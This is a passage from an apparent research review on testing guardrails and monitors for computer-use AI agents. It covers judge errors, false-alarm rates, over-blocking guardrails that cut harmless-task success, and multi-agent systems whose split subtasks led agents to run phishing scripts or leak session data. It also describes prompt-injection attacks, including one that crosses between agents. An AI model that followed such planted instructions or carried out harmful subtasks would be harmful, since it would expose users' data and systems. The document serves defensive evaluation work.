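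Many checker errors affect runs with and without the defence equally. An impossible task fails in both, so it shrinks the measured difference but doesn't create one. Wrongly marking completed tasks as failed can create a difference if the defence changes how the agent works. One run in *Agentic Reward Modeling* was marked as failed because the agent had finished the task with shell commands instead of the graphical interface. A guardrail that blocks scripts would push the agent towards clicking, which could raise the measured success rate even if the agent completed no more tasks, because the checker would accept more of the completed ones.

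### When the judge misses more harm in one arm

Let $A$ be the true ASR, $s$ the share of harmful runs that an AI judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. The measured ASR is

$$\text{measured ASR} = sA + f(1-A)$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same in both arms, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $s-f$, which makes a defence look somewhat weaker than it is. For example, if a judge catches 90% of harms ($s=0.90$) and wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs ($f=0.05$), a true reduction of 30 points would appear as 25.5.

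Unequal errors can create an effect from nothing. Suppose the true ASR is 50% in both arms and the judge never flags a harmless run. If it catches 95% of harms in the baseline but only 80% in the defended runs, the readings are

$$0.95 \times 50\% = 47.5\% \qquad 0.80 \times 50\% = 40\%$$

The defence prevents no harmful runs, even though it appears to prevent 7.5 per hundred. More runs would only make the false effect more statistically significant.

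A defended transcript may contain warnings and blocked actions, and a judge might conclude from these that the run ended safely even though the agent caused harm later. The judge's agreement with human experts can also vary with the kind of agent. Ding and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o (2024), with human experts on the 250 OS-BLIND tasks that needed a judge. They used weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.945 for runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet as an end-to-end agent and 0.864 for runs by the multi-agent system CoAct-1.

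Both figures are high, but they don't show whether the judge missed harms or raised false alarms, so readers can't use them to correct the ASR. The lower figure also doesn't prove that the judge made more mistakes with CoAct-1, because kappa depends on how common harm is, and harm was more common with CoAct-1. If a judge and a human agree on 95% of runs and each labels 70% of runs harmful, kappa is 0.88. If each labels 90% harmful, the same agreement gives a kappa of 0.72. Counts of missed harms and false alarms for each agent and arm would be more useful.

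### Making the scores more trustworthy

A check of the machine's state can replace the AI judge for many kinds of harm. In the invoice task, the mail server's log shows whether the mailbox went to the attacker, whatever the agent wrote about it. Ding and colleagues scored their 50 pop-up tasks from the coordinates of the agent's clicks, without an AI judge. State checks also need testing, on runs that reach the same result by different routes.

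Where a judge is necessary, it should answer a narrow question about the outcome, such as whether the agent submitted the password. Judges agree less when they have to explain what went wrong. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, the kappa between GPT-5.5 (2026) and a Claude Sonnet model was 0.71 for the verdict and 0.41 for the cause of failure. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) also reports lower agreement with human labels on the agent's process than on its outcome.

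A consistent judge can still be wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, AI judges had to find the step where a run went wrong. GPT-5.5 gave the same answer in all three passes on only six of 20 runs. The GPT-6 judges did so on 15 and 19 of 20, but they reported mistakes in eight of ten runs that had succeeded.

The judge also shouldn't know which arm a run came from. Researchers can remove the guardrail's messages and labels before scoring, provided they keep the agent's actions and the screenshots. In Dong and colleagues' audit, removing the screenshots reduced the number of wrongly rejected solutions that GPT-5.5 found from 14 to eight, and the number that the Claude model found from ten to six. Blinding will sometimes be imperfect, because an agent that suddenly apologises and tries a different action reveals that the guardrail was present.

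Human reviewers then need to check a random sample from both arms, including runs that the judge called harmless, because any harms it missed are among those runs. In the false-effect example, about 5% of the baseline runs that the judge called harmless would be harmful, compared with about 17% of the defended ones. A sample of 100 such runs from each arm would probably reveal the problem. Checking only the flagged runs would miss it, because every flag in that example is correct. If the sample shows unequal errors, the researcher can correct the measured rates or, better, fix the judge and rescore every run.

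Human labels contain errors too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers*, an expert rechecked 30 runs that human annotators had marked as successful and judged eight of them to be failures. In Dong and colleagues' audit, four raters (two AI models and two groups of people) reviewed the same 104 runs, and the share of verdicts each considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Those runs deliberately included every case on which the AI judges disagreed, so agreement on ordinary runs should be better. Having two people label each sampled run independently is still worthwhile. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) sends ambiguous runs to a second review and records whether the agent had already completed the task before it stopped. With that record, an evaluator could tell whether a defence prevents the agent from saving the invoice or only confuses its final answer.

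### Crashes and provider rejections

Some runs end for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. The virtual machine may freeze, the run may hit the provider's usage limit, or the provider's safety filter may block the attack's text. A scoring script that checks only for harm counts all of these runs as safe, while one that checks only for completed work counts them all as failures.

*EnvOS* (2026) tests whether an evaluation system detects such problems by giving it runs with known faults. Its pipeline rejected runs that ended because of a provider limit, an infrastructure error or a fault in the test software. Three simpler scorers accepted all of these as ordinary results, along with a run that had used the wrong model. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which studies agents that search for information, began with 1,674 runs marked wrong. Annotators removed 431 of them, about a quarter, because of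 scoring errors, flawed questions, incomplete records or environment failures.

Rejections can reverse a result if they are more common in one arm. Suppose 30 of 100 baseline runs end in harm and none are rejected, while 20 of 100 defended runs end in harm and the provider rejects another 12. The defended ASR is 20% if the rejected runs count as safe and 22.7% if they are left out. If all 12 would have ended in harm, it would be 32%, higher than the baseline's 30%. The best solution is to repeat all four cells of an affected task, as in the setup routine. If the provider keeps refusing, the study should report the number of rejected runs and the range of possible ASRs.

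Malformed output should also be counted separately. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) does this in 18 trials of AI agents that defend a computer network. The agent contained the attack in 13 trials, produced a report that the software couldn't accept in four, and decided not to act in one. Reporting only the total of five failures would have hidden that most were formatting problems.

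However, some technical failures are not noise. Mustahsan and colleagues counted any query that took longer than 120 seconds as a wrong answer, because a user would not have received an answer either. If a guardrail slows the agent so much that it times out, the defence caused the timeout, which should stay in the results.

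## Does a guardrail that judges single actions well make whole runs safer?

Developers can test a guardrail without running an agent. People label stored actions as acceptable or not, the guardrail judges the same actions, and the developer counts how often its judgements match the labels. This takes few resources, and developers can test every guardrail on the same actions. A second test, which takes more resources, attaches the guardrail to a working agent and compares runs with and without it.

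A test on a single stored action ends with the guardrail's decision, so it can't show what would happen next. After a block, the agent might choose a safer action, try the same thing another way or give up. After an allowed action, later steps might lead to harm. Test sets also contain a higher share of bad actions than ordinary use, where most actions are harmless, because a set with only two bad actions in a thousand would measure very little.

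### DeAction on stored actions

Ning and colleagues tested DeAction both ways. For the stored test they built MisActBench, which has 2,264 actions from 558 runs. Three people labelled each action and judged 1,000 to be misaligned with the user's request. Of these, 562 followed planted instructions, 210 caused harm through the agent's own error, and 228 were harmless but irrelevant to the task.

Ning and colleagues collected the attacks by running agents from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks, including OS-Harm and RedTeamCUA, and keeping only the runs in which the attack succeeded. Accidental harm is rare in ordinary runs, so they also inserted examples of it into recorded runs. In one example, the user wants the subtitles extracted from a video, and the agent in the altered run then deletes the video, as if tidying up.

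At each step, DeAction receives the user's request, the screenshot, the proposed action and a short summary of each earlier step. Its quick check approves plainly useful actions and passes the rest to a longer analysis. In live runs, when DeAction rejects an action, the agent receives that analysis and can revise its proposal up to three times.

The usual scores for a stored test are precision (the share of flagged actions that are bad), recall (the share of bad actions that the guardrail flags) and F1, which combines them:

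$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

These are some results on MisActBench. The last column can be calculated from the other columns and the number of actions of each kind. InferAct and Task Shield are rival guardrails that Ning and colleagues adapted to work with screenshots. All the models date from 2025.

| Guardrail and its model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Acceptable actions flagged |
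|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction, GPT-5.1 Thinking | 89.9% | 76.8% | 82.8% | 7% |
| DeAction, GPT-5.1 Instant | 73.4% | 86.4% | 79.4% | 25% |
| InferAct, GPT-5.1 Instant | 51.4% | 87.3% | 64.7% | 65% |
| Task Shield, GPT-5.1 Instant | 51.4% | 88.8% | 65.1% | 66% |

A guardrail's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends heavily on how common bad actions are. Bad actions make up 44% of the total in MisActBench, where DeAction with GPT-5.1 Thinking has a precision of 90%. If they made up 2% and the guardrail made errors at the same rates, its precision would fall to about 19%.

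### False alarms add up over a run

A run contains many actions, and each one is a chance for a false alarm. If a guardrail wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If a guardrail wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, it would interrupt $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, of harmless 20-step runs. Twenty steps is a realistic length, since *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) recorded 6,883 actions over 361 OSWorld tasks, about 19 per task. To keep interruptions to 5% of harmless runs, the guardrail could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 400.

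Independence is a simplification. If one kind of dialog box causes most of the errors, the alarms will bunch together in fewer runs.

Because harm is rare, false alarms can also greatly outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 runs would end in harm and the guardrail catches nine of them. With the same 5% rate, it would interrupt about 635 of the 990 harmless runs, or about 71 for each harmful run it catches.

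Lower rates are possible in a narrower setting. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which model-based classifiers handle approvals instead of the user. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic's own error rates of 0.4% false alarms on real traffic and 17% misses on real overeager actions. If the 0.4% is a rate per action, about 8% of 20-step runs would have at least one false alarm. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

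Another approach is to set the threshold on whole runs from the start. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm risk as the chance of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. Kumar and colleagues' monitor controls a similar rate. It adds up signs of trouble, such as repeated actions or unexpected screens:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

Here $S_t$ is the suspicion score for step $t$ and $W_t$ is the running total. The effect of one odd step fades, but several in succession push the total over a threshold, which Kumar and colleagues chose using successful runs. On an agent built with Qwen3.7-plus (2026), the monitor raised an alarm in 6.6% of successful runs and 42.3% of failed ones. It predicts task failure, so it may not flag an agent that leaks a password while completing its task.

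### DeAction in live runs

For the live test, Ning and colleagues attached DeAction, running on GPT-5.1 Instant, to three agents from 2025. The attacks came from RedTeamCUA, the benchmark of web injections that target the user's desktop, and the clean tasks came from OSWorld.

| Agent | ASR | Success under attack | Clean success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 44% → 76% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
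| OpenAI CUA | 42% → 4% | 82% → 84% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 48% → 60% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

According to the paper's appendix, the attacked figures come from the 50 tasks with the highest ASR in RedTeamCUA's original experiments. Successful attacks therefore fell from 30 to 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 21 to 2 for OpenAI CUA and from 16 to 1 for OpenCUA-72B. The paper doesn't give paired outcomes, but even in the least favourable case, where every remaining success was on a task that had been safe in the baseline, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value below 0.001 for each agent. The reduction is real, but it doesn't estimate the average benefit across RedTeamCUA because the tasks were chosen for their high ASR.

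The clean results are much weaker evidence. Ning and colleagues copied the baselines from the OSWorld leaderboard instead of running them again, so the runs with and without the guardrail differ in date and possibly in other ways. The 2.2-point loss for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about eight tasks out of roughly 360, is well within chance, and so is the 4.7-point gain for OpenAI CUA. That gain shrank to 1.1 points when Ning and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5 mini doing the quick check and the summaries. The attack success rate was 8% for all three agents in this cheaper version, so most of the protection remained.

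DeAction took up 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds in an average step. The quick check approved 45% of actions by itself, in about 3.2 seconds each.

On OSWorld, where there was no attacker, DeAction flagged 15.9% of steps. If each flag had ended the run, and flags were independent, about 93% of 15-step runs would have stopped early. The success rate on OSWorld barely changed because the agents could try again. Across both benchmarks, they corrected 78% of flagged actions, most at the first attempt. Some of the OSWorld flags were probably justified, since agents also go off task without an attacker, but the paper doesn't include a count.

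Ning and colleagues tested the rival defences only on OpenCUA-72B, to save money. The attack success rate was 24% with a safety system prompt, 26% with PromptArmor, which warns the agent about injections it finds on the screen, and 22% with either Task Shield or InferAct. With DeAction, it was 2%.

These last results are hard to reconcile with the stored test. With the same underlying model, GPT-5.1 Instant, the three action checks had almost identical recall on MisActBench, between 86% and 89%, but the two other than DeAction flagged about 65% of acceptable actions. A developer would have expected all three to give similar protection and those two to reduce clean success far more. In the live runs, 11 attacks succeeded with each of those two and one with DeAction, but their clean success was only about three points lower than DeAction's. InferAct, one of the two, had the highest task success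 under attack, at 70% compared with DeAction's 60%.

Better feedback from DeAction could explain its lower ASR. Alternatively, the rival guardrails may have missed more injections but caught more bad actions of other kinds, a difference that overall recall would not show. The published results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### When the interruption does the damage

Some agents cope badly with interruptions. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an agent was about to fail. Its AUROC on stored steps was 0.94, meaning it gave a step from a failing run a higher risk score than one from a successful run 94% of the time. In live runs, each warning undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. On 100 questions, the success rate of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 (2025) fell from 64% to 38%, while that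 of an agent built on GLM-4.7 (2025) stayed at 70%.

Poor predictions explained little of the drop in success. With Qwen-3-8B (2025) as the backbone, success fell from 57% to 51% when the predictor chose when to interrupt, and to 49% when the researchers interrupted equally often at random. How early the interruption came mattered more. Nearly all the losses followed interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer and then abandoned it. When the researchers allowed interruptions only after step 5, success was 53%.

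Vasudev and colleagues express the net effect as

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

where $p$ is the share of tasks that fail in the baseline, $r$ the share of those that intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of would-be successes that it ruins. A good predictor increases $r$ only if the agent can use the warning. When failures are rare, even a small $d$ can outweigh the rescues. The predictor targeted wrong answers instead of harm, but the same sum applies to a guardrail if "success" means safe success.

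*LEANGUARD* (2026) shows how large $d$ can become with a strict guardrail. Across six domains, the guardrail cut the success rate of direct attacks on tool-calling agents from 59.9% to 2.5%. It also cut the success rate on harmless tasks from 60.2% to 24.3%, even though the agents received feedback after each block.

### OSGuard: hazards in the files and settings

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) also ran both tests, but with harmless requests and no attacker. In their stored test, human annotators labelled 80 of the 324 actions as allowed, 116 as unrelated to the task but harmless, and 128 as unsafe. The guardrail is a general-purpose model with a safety prompt. It receives the request, the current screen and the proposed action, but no history. Gemini 3 Pro Preview (2025) was the most accurate, with 79.9% of its labels correct, compared with 63.3% for GPT-5.1 and 60.2%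 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For the live test, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan made 45 tasks out of 40 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete. They left each instruction unchanged and added a hazard to the desktop, but always left a safe way to finish. In one task, the user wants a document exported as a PDF, and a different PDF already has that name. In another, the user wants project changes pushed to a code repository, and the folder now contains a file of secret keys. Scripts then check whether the agent did what the user asked and what state it left the machine in, for example whether the old PDF is intact.

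Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran each task with and without the Gemini guardrail. If the guardrail blocked an action, the agent got its reasons and up to two more attempts before the run ended. Unsafe completion fell from 37.8% to 33.3%, and safe success stayed at 62.2%. In numbers of tasks, the paired outcomes were:

| | Safe success with guardrail | Unsafe completion with guardrail | Run stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
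| 28 safe successes in the baseline | 27 | 0 | 1 |
| 17 unsafe completions in the baseline | 1 | 15 | 1 |

In the notation of Vasudev and colleagues, the guardrail rescued one of 17 tasks and ruined one of 28, so its net effect was zero. It prevented two unsafe completions and caused none, which gives a p-value of 0.5. Only three of the 45 tasks changed outcome, which chance could easily explain.

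The sample is small, but it is enough to rule out a large benefit. If the guardrail prevented 2 of 17 unsafe completions, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 1% to 36%. Even the upper end is far below the 90% reduction that DeAction achieved with the same agent model.

### Why did 80% accuracy help so little?

Most of the 324 stored actions don't resemble the hazards in the live tasks. For 217 of them, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan interrupted an ordinary run and had an AI model invent a new task from that point, so the proposed action often had little to do with the user's request. Another 49 came from ordinary OSWorld runs, and Gemini labelled them all correctly.

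Only 58 actions came from runs of the modified tasks. Gemini labelled 29 of them correctly, or 50%. A guardrail that allowed everything would have scored 53%, because 31 of the 58 were acceptable. The published precision and F1 scores imply that Gemini recognised about 28 of those 31 but correctly labelled only about one of the 27 unrelated or unsafe actions. It may have blocked some of the others under the wrong label. On this evidence, the live guardrail failed mainly because it didn't recognise the hazards, and a stored test made only of actions from these runs would have predicted the result.

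Some harm also involves no bad action. In one modified task, the spreadsheet already contains a row of monthly totals with a wrong figure, which the agent is supposed to notice. Using the row as it stands violates the safety condition, but the agent's mistake is failing to check it. *LEANGUARD* has a similar limitation. In all 289 attacks that succeeded despite the guardrail and its feedback, the guardrail had allowed no action that changed anything, and in 158 of them it had allowed no action at all. Blocking more changes to files or accounts would therefore not have prevented the harm.

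### Why did the two live tests disagree?

In agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeAction cut harmful runs from 30 to 3 out of 50, and the OSGuard guardrail cut them from 17 to 15 out of 45. Both studies used the same agent model, so it can't explain the gap, but the agents' scaffolds may have differed. The studies also used different hazards, guardrail designs and guardrail models, and only DeAction had a summary of earlier steps.

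The main reason is probably the kind of hazard. A planted instruction is visible on the screen and usually asks for something the user never mentioned, and both features help the guardrail detect it. The user did ask for the PDF export, which is harmful only because of a file that may not be on the screen. In MisActBench, DeAction caught 90% of the actions that followed planted instructions and 74% of those that caused accidental harm. The true gap may be wider, because many of the accidents in MisActBench are extra steps, such as deleting the video, and these are easier to spot than a requested step with a hidden side effect.

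Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also tested DeAction on their stored actions, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its model. It scored 46.5% on the 58 actions from modified tasks, no better than Gemini, which suggests that DeAction's design wouldn't have improved the live result. Its score over all 324 actions was 58%, compared with 84% on MisActBench, but most of that drop comes from a difference in labels. MisActBench only requires a guardrail to judge whether an action is misaligned, whereas *OSGuard* counts it as an error if the guardrail blocks an unsafe action as "unrelated". The published scores imply that DeAction was right about whether to allow or block about 81% of the actions.

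DeAction already predicts the outcome of each doubtful action, and more prediction may not prevent hidden side effects. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more on predicted consequences did not steadily improve safety and could reduce task completion.

Neither study ran DeAction live on the 45 modified tasks or the Gemini guardrail on the 50 RedTeamCUA tasks. Adding these two tests, with the same agent and the same guardrail model in every run, would show how much of the difference comes from the hazards and how much from the guardrail's design.

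## What changes when the agent is a multi-agent system?

A guardrail on an end-to-end agent can compare each proposed action with the user's request. In a multi-agent system, the GUI operator may receive only a subtask, such as opening the third email and saving the attachment. A guardrail on the operator also receives only the subtask unless the tester gives it more context. Results from an end-to-end agent may therefore not apply to a multi-agent system, even when both run on the same model.

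### Claude 4.5 Sonnet alone and in CoAct-1

The most direct evidence for desktop agents comes from Ding and colleagues, published in April 2026. They tested eight end-to-end agents and seven configurations of three multi-agent systems (CoAct-1, Agent-S2 and Jedi) on OS-BLIND's 300 harmless-looking tasks. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the any-of-three count. In their headline result, ASR rose from 73.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet alone to 92.7% in a multi-agent system.

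The results by harm category show that the 92.7% comes from a version of CoAct-1 that used GPT-5 as the orchestrator and Sonnet only as the GUI operator. Readers can calculate these totals from the category results. Every model in the table dates from 2025.

| Agent | Orchestrator | GUI operator | Attempted rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | none | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 73.0% |
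| CoAct-1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 99.3% | 90.7% |
| CoAct-1 | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 98.3% | 92.7% |
| Agent-S2 | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| Jedi | GPT-5 | Jedi-7B | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| End-to-end | none | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 95.0% |
| CoAct-1 | GPT-5 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 99.3% | 92.3% |
| CoAct-1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 98.7% | 83.3% |

With Sonnet in both roles, the number of harmful tasks rises from 219 to 272, an increase of 17.7 points instead of 19.7. This difference is too large to be due to chance. The paper doesn't give paired outcomes, but even with the least favourable pairing, McNemar's test gives a p-value far below 0.001.

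The step limits also differed. Sonnet alone could take 15 steps, while CoAct-1 could take 25, with up to five orchestrator turns and up to five steps per subtask. Extra steps give an agent more chances to finish something harmful, but the attempted rate shows that they can explain only a little of the gap. Sonnet alone refused 74 tasks in all three runs, and a longer limit wouldn't have changed those refusals. It proceeded at least once without causing harm on only seven tasks. If extra steps had made all seven harmful, its ASR would have been 75.3%, still 15 points below CoAct-1's.

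The main result therefore still holds. When Sonnet filled both roles in CoAct-1, the number of tasks refused in every run fell from 74 to two. But CoAct-1 also differs from the end-to-end agent in its prompts and memory, so this comparison alone can't show that dividing the work caused the drop.

Ding and colleagues go further and call the loss of safety a fundamental flaw of multi-agent systems. Their other results don't support a claim that broad. In Agent-S2 and Jedi, the operator carries out single actions and GPT-5 makes most of the decisions. They didn't test GPT-5 alone, so the high ASRs of those two systems may reflect how GPT-5 behaves in any scaffold.

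UI-TARS's ASR instead fell, from 95.0% alone to 83.3% under a Sonnet orchestrator. Few of the avoided harms were due to consistent refusals, since the system still attempted 98.7% of tasks. It may have failed more often because the two models coordinated badly, or the orchestrator may have avoided some dangers without refusing the task.

The rise for Sonnet also varied by type of harm. With Sonnet in both roles, the count for harmful fraud and forgery tasks rose from 8 to 15 out of 19. The count for harmful pop-up tasks fell from 47 to 44 out of 50. Sonnet alone had almost never refused those tasks, so the count had little room to rise.

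### Do subtasks hide the user's purpose?

Ding and colleagues suggest that the operator complies because a subtask leaves out the purpose that would have shown the danger. In one of their examples, Sonnet working alone identified an email as phishing and refused to download and run the attached script. When given the same job as a series of subtasks, it downloaded and ran the script.

To test this explanation, they took 43 tasks that Sonnet had always refused when working alone but that CoAct-1, with GPT-5 as orchestrator and Sonnet as operator, had never refused. For each task, they combined all the orchestrator's subtasks into one list and gave it to Sonnet as an end-to-end agent. They also showed Sonnet the list with the first screenshot, asked it to work out what the user wanted, and tested the instruction it wrote.

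| What Sonnet received | ASR on the 43 tasks |
|---|---|
| Original instruction (fresh runs) | 27.9% |
| Full list of subtasks | 79.1% |
| Instruction reconstructed from the list | 86.1% |

This is better evidence than the comparison of whole systems, because only the text of the instruction changed. The operator in CoAct-1 receives one subtask at a time, so it has even less information than Sonnet had here.

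The size of the increase won't apply to ordinary tasks, though, because the researchers selected only tasks that CoAct-1 had never refused, so Sonnet was already known to accept their subtasks. A subtask list also spells out the harmful steps as well as leaving out the purpose, and Sonnet may have assumed that the user had approved those steps. Giving Sonnet the original instruction followed by the list would separate the two explanations. If ASR fell back towards 27.9%, the missing purpose would be the likelier cause.

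When reconstructing the instructions, Sonnet could read the entire list of subtasks and still not recover whatever had made it refuse the original. A guardrail that receives only subtasks may not be able to recover it either.

### Longer subtasks and earlier refusals

Nearly all refusals in CoAct-1 came from the orchestrator before it had delegated anything. Ding and colleagues therefore tested whether the size of the subtasks affects how often it refuses. They used 80 tasks on which CoAct-1, again with GPT-5 and Sonnet, had caused harm at least once. They kept the operator's total at 20 steps and varied how many it could take per subtask.

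| Steps per subtask | Orchestrator's turns | Refused by the orchestrator | Refused by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 15 | 2 |

An orchestrator with one turn has to write out the whole plan, such as logging in to the bank and transferring the money, which makes a dangerous plan easier to recognise. The increase in the orchestrator's refusals from five to 15 is probably not due to chance, since the exact McNemar p-value is between 0.002 and 0.04, depending on how many tasks it refused in both settings. But even in the best setting, 63 of the 80 tasks drew no refusal from any agent, and the paper doesn't report how the attack success rate changed.

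Counting only refusals also misses some of the benefit, because with 20-step subtasks the orchestrator sometimes replaced a dangerous job with a safe one instead of refusing. When one user wanted to unfreeze an account by following the steps in an email that was phishing for a cryptocurrency wallet's recovery phrase, the orchestrator told the operator to report the email as phishing and click nothing in it. In another run, it told the operator to paste a destructive command into the terminal but not to press Enter.

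### Agents that share a task without becoming less safe

In both experiments above, the user's request was harmless. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, tested openly harmful requests in 13 architectures, without any added defence. They used browser tasks, coding tasks and 44 desktop tasks from *OS-Harm*, and recorded the stage at which each run stopped. These are some results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model:

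| Tasks and architecture | Refused while planning | Refused later | Some harm, task unfinished | Harmful task finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, one agent | 75% | 1% | 14% | 10% |
| Browser, orchestrator and one executor, one action at a time | 82% | 4% | 11% | 3% |
| Browser, orchestrator and two specialists | 40% | 2% | 20% | 38% |
| Desktop, one agent | 68.2% | 9.1% | 18.2% | 4.5% |
| Desktop, orchestrator and four specialists | 63.6% | 20.5% | 6.8% | 9.1% |
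| Desktop, chain of four specialists | 65.9% | 11.4% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

On the browser tasks, adding an orchestrator above a single executor did not make the system less safe and may have made it safer. Dividing the browser's tools between two specialists nearly quadrupled the share of harmful tasks that the system completed. The system with two specialists also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the single agent (95.2% against 92.9%), so it would have looked like an improvement if only ability had been tested.

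The desktop results are less clear. The chain finished seven harmful tasks and the single agent finished two, but each took at least one harmful action in ten of the 44 tasks. The chain therefore looks more dangerous only if partial harm isn't counted. Even if the chain finished both of the single agent's tasks and five others, the p-value for the difference would be 0.06. The experiment also can't show how the architecture affects ordinary desktop work, because GPT-4o completed only one of 50 OSWorld tasks as a single agent and none in any multi-agent version.

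Other browser results partly support the idea that splitting a task into subtasks hides its purpose. When four specialists talked to each other directly and each could see the whole task, the system finished 7% of harmful tasks. When the same four received separate instructions from an orchestrator, it finished 31%. But when the orchestrator's specialists could also see everything the other agents had seen, thought and done, the system still finished 33%. Like the result with reconstructed instructions in the 43-task experiment, this suggests that giving a model access to the relevant facts doesn't make it put them together.

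Architecture also affected when the system refused. On coding tasks, moving from one agent to an orchestrator with two specialists cut refusals during planning from 84.4% to 14.4%, while later refusals rose from 2.5% to 35.6%. A defence that strengthened only the planning stage would have left much of the refusing to the specialists.

Newer models completed far fewer of the harmful browser tasks. GPT-5.4 (2026) completed at most 3% in any architecture, and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) at most 7%. Hagag and colleagues conclude that strong safety training can limit the effects of dividing a task. This may hold only when the request itself is harmful, since even a fragment of such a request can reveal the harm.

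### The same prompt defence in one agent and in several

Malla and Siby compared single-agent and multi-agent versions of web agents, keeping the model, tools and task the same. Their agents read a text description of each page instead of a screenshot. The multi-agent version had a dispatcher, an agent in charge of passwords and five specialists. Two of the attacks aimed to steal saved login details or session data, the tokens that keep a user signed in. This table gives the share of runs in which the attacker received everything:

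| Model | Login details, one agent | Login details, several agents | Session data, one agent | Session data, several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

Each figure covers 36 runs of one scenario, split equally among standard prompts, prompts with added safety instructions and a mode with extra reasoning. The gaps for GPT-5.4 on login details and for Sonnet 4.6 on session data are much larger than chance would explain. But 36 runs of one scenario provide little evidence about other tasks.

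For GPT-5.2, the multi-agent version looked safer against the theft of session data, but it never warned the user about the attack. Malla and Siby read the logs of the 26 GPT-based multi-agent runs that did not leak the data and found that 22 had stopped because an agent mistakenly treated a tool as unavailable, an error that would also stop ordinary work.

The safety instructions worked less consistently in the multi-agent versions. They brought ASR for session data theft to zero in three of the four single agents but in only one of the four multi-agent systems. Part of the reason was that most of the single agents became much less likely to open the malicious page, while the multi-agent systems opened it about as often as before. A developer who tested the instructions on GPT-5.4 alone would have seen no leaks and could have wrongly expected the same from the multi-agent version.

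Some attacks have no single-agent version. Malla and Siby tested an attack that makes two agents pass a task back and forth until the software crashes. It succeeded in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2 and in none with Sonnet 4.6. The baseline for testing a defence against such an attack has to be the same multi-agent system without the defence.

### Protecting each agent or the whole system

The CaMeL defence shows how protection can fail between agents. It uses two models, one of which receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out before the agent reads any outside content. The other processes outside content, such as emails, but can't call tools. A planted instruction can therefore change the data in the program but can't add a new action.

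Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, applied CaMeL to every agent in a multi-agent system running on GPT-5.2 (2025), and an injection still worked. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applications. A database agent fetched the applications, which contained a planted instruction, and the orchestrator put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request, so it followed the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

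Their solution, Multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the software rejects any that depend on a tool's output. The other carries data that the receiving agent can use but its planning model can't read. In the example, the messaging agent would plan from an instruction to send the attached content to the named colleague, without seeing the content.

Peters-Gill and colleagues compared the undefended system, CaMeL on each agent and Multi-CaMeL. They used MultiAgentDojo, a multi-agent adaptation of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked runs for each model and condition:

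| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, CaMeL on each agent | ASR, Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (2025) | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent accounts for almost all of the reduction. Multi-CaMeL stopped the last nine or so successful attacks out of 4,745, all of which had crossed from one agent to another in the way described. The benchmark's attacks were not designed to exploit the gap between agents, so the small number doesn't show that the gap is unimportant. With GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded even without a defence.

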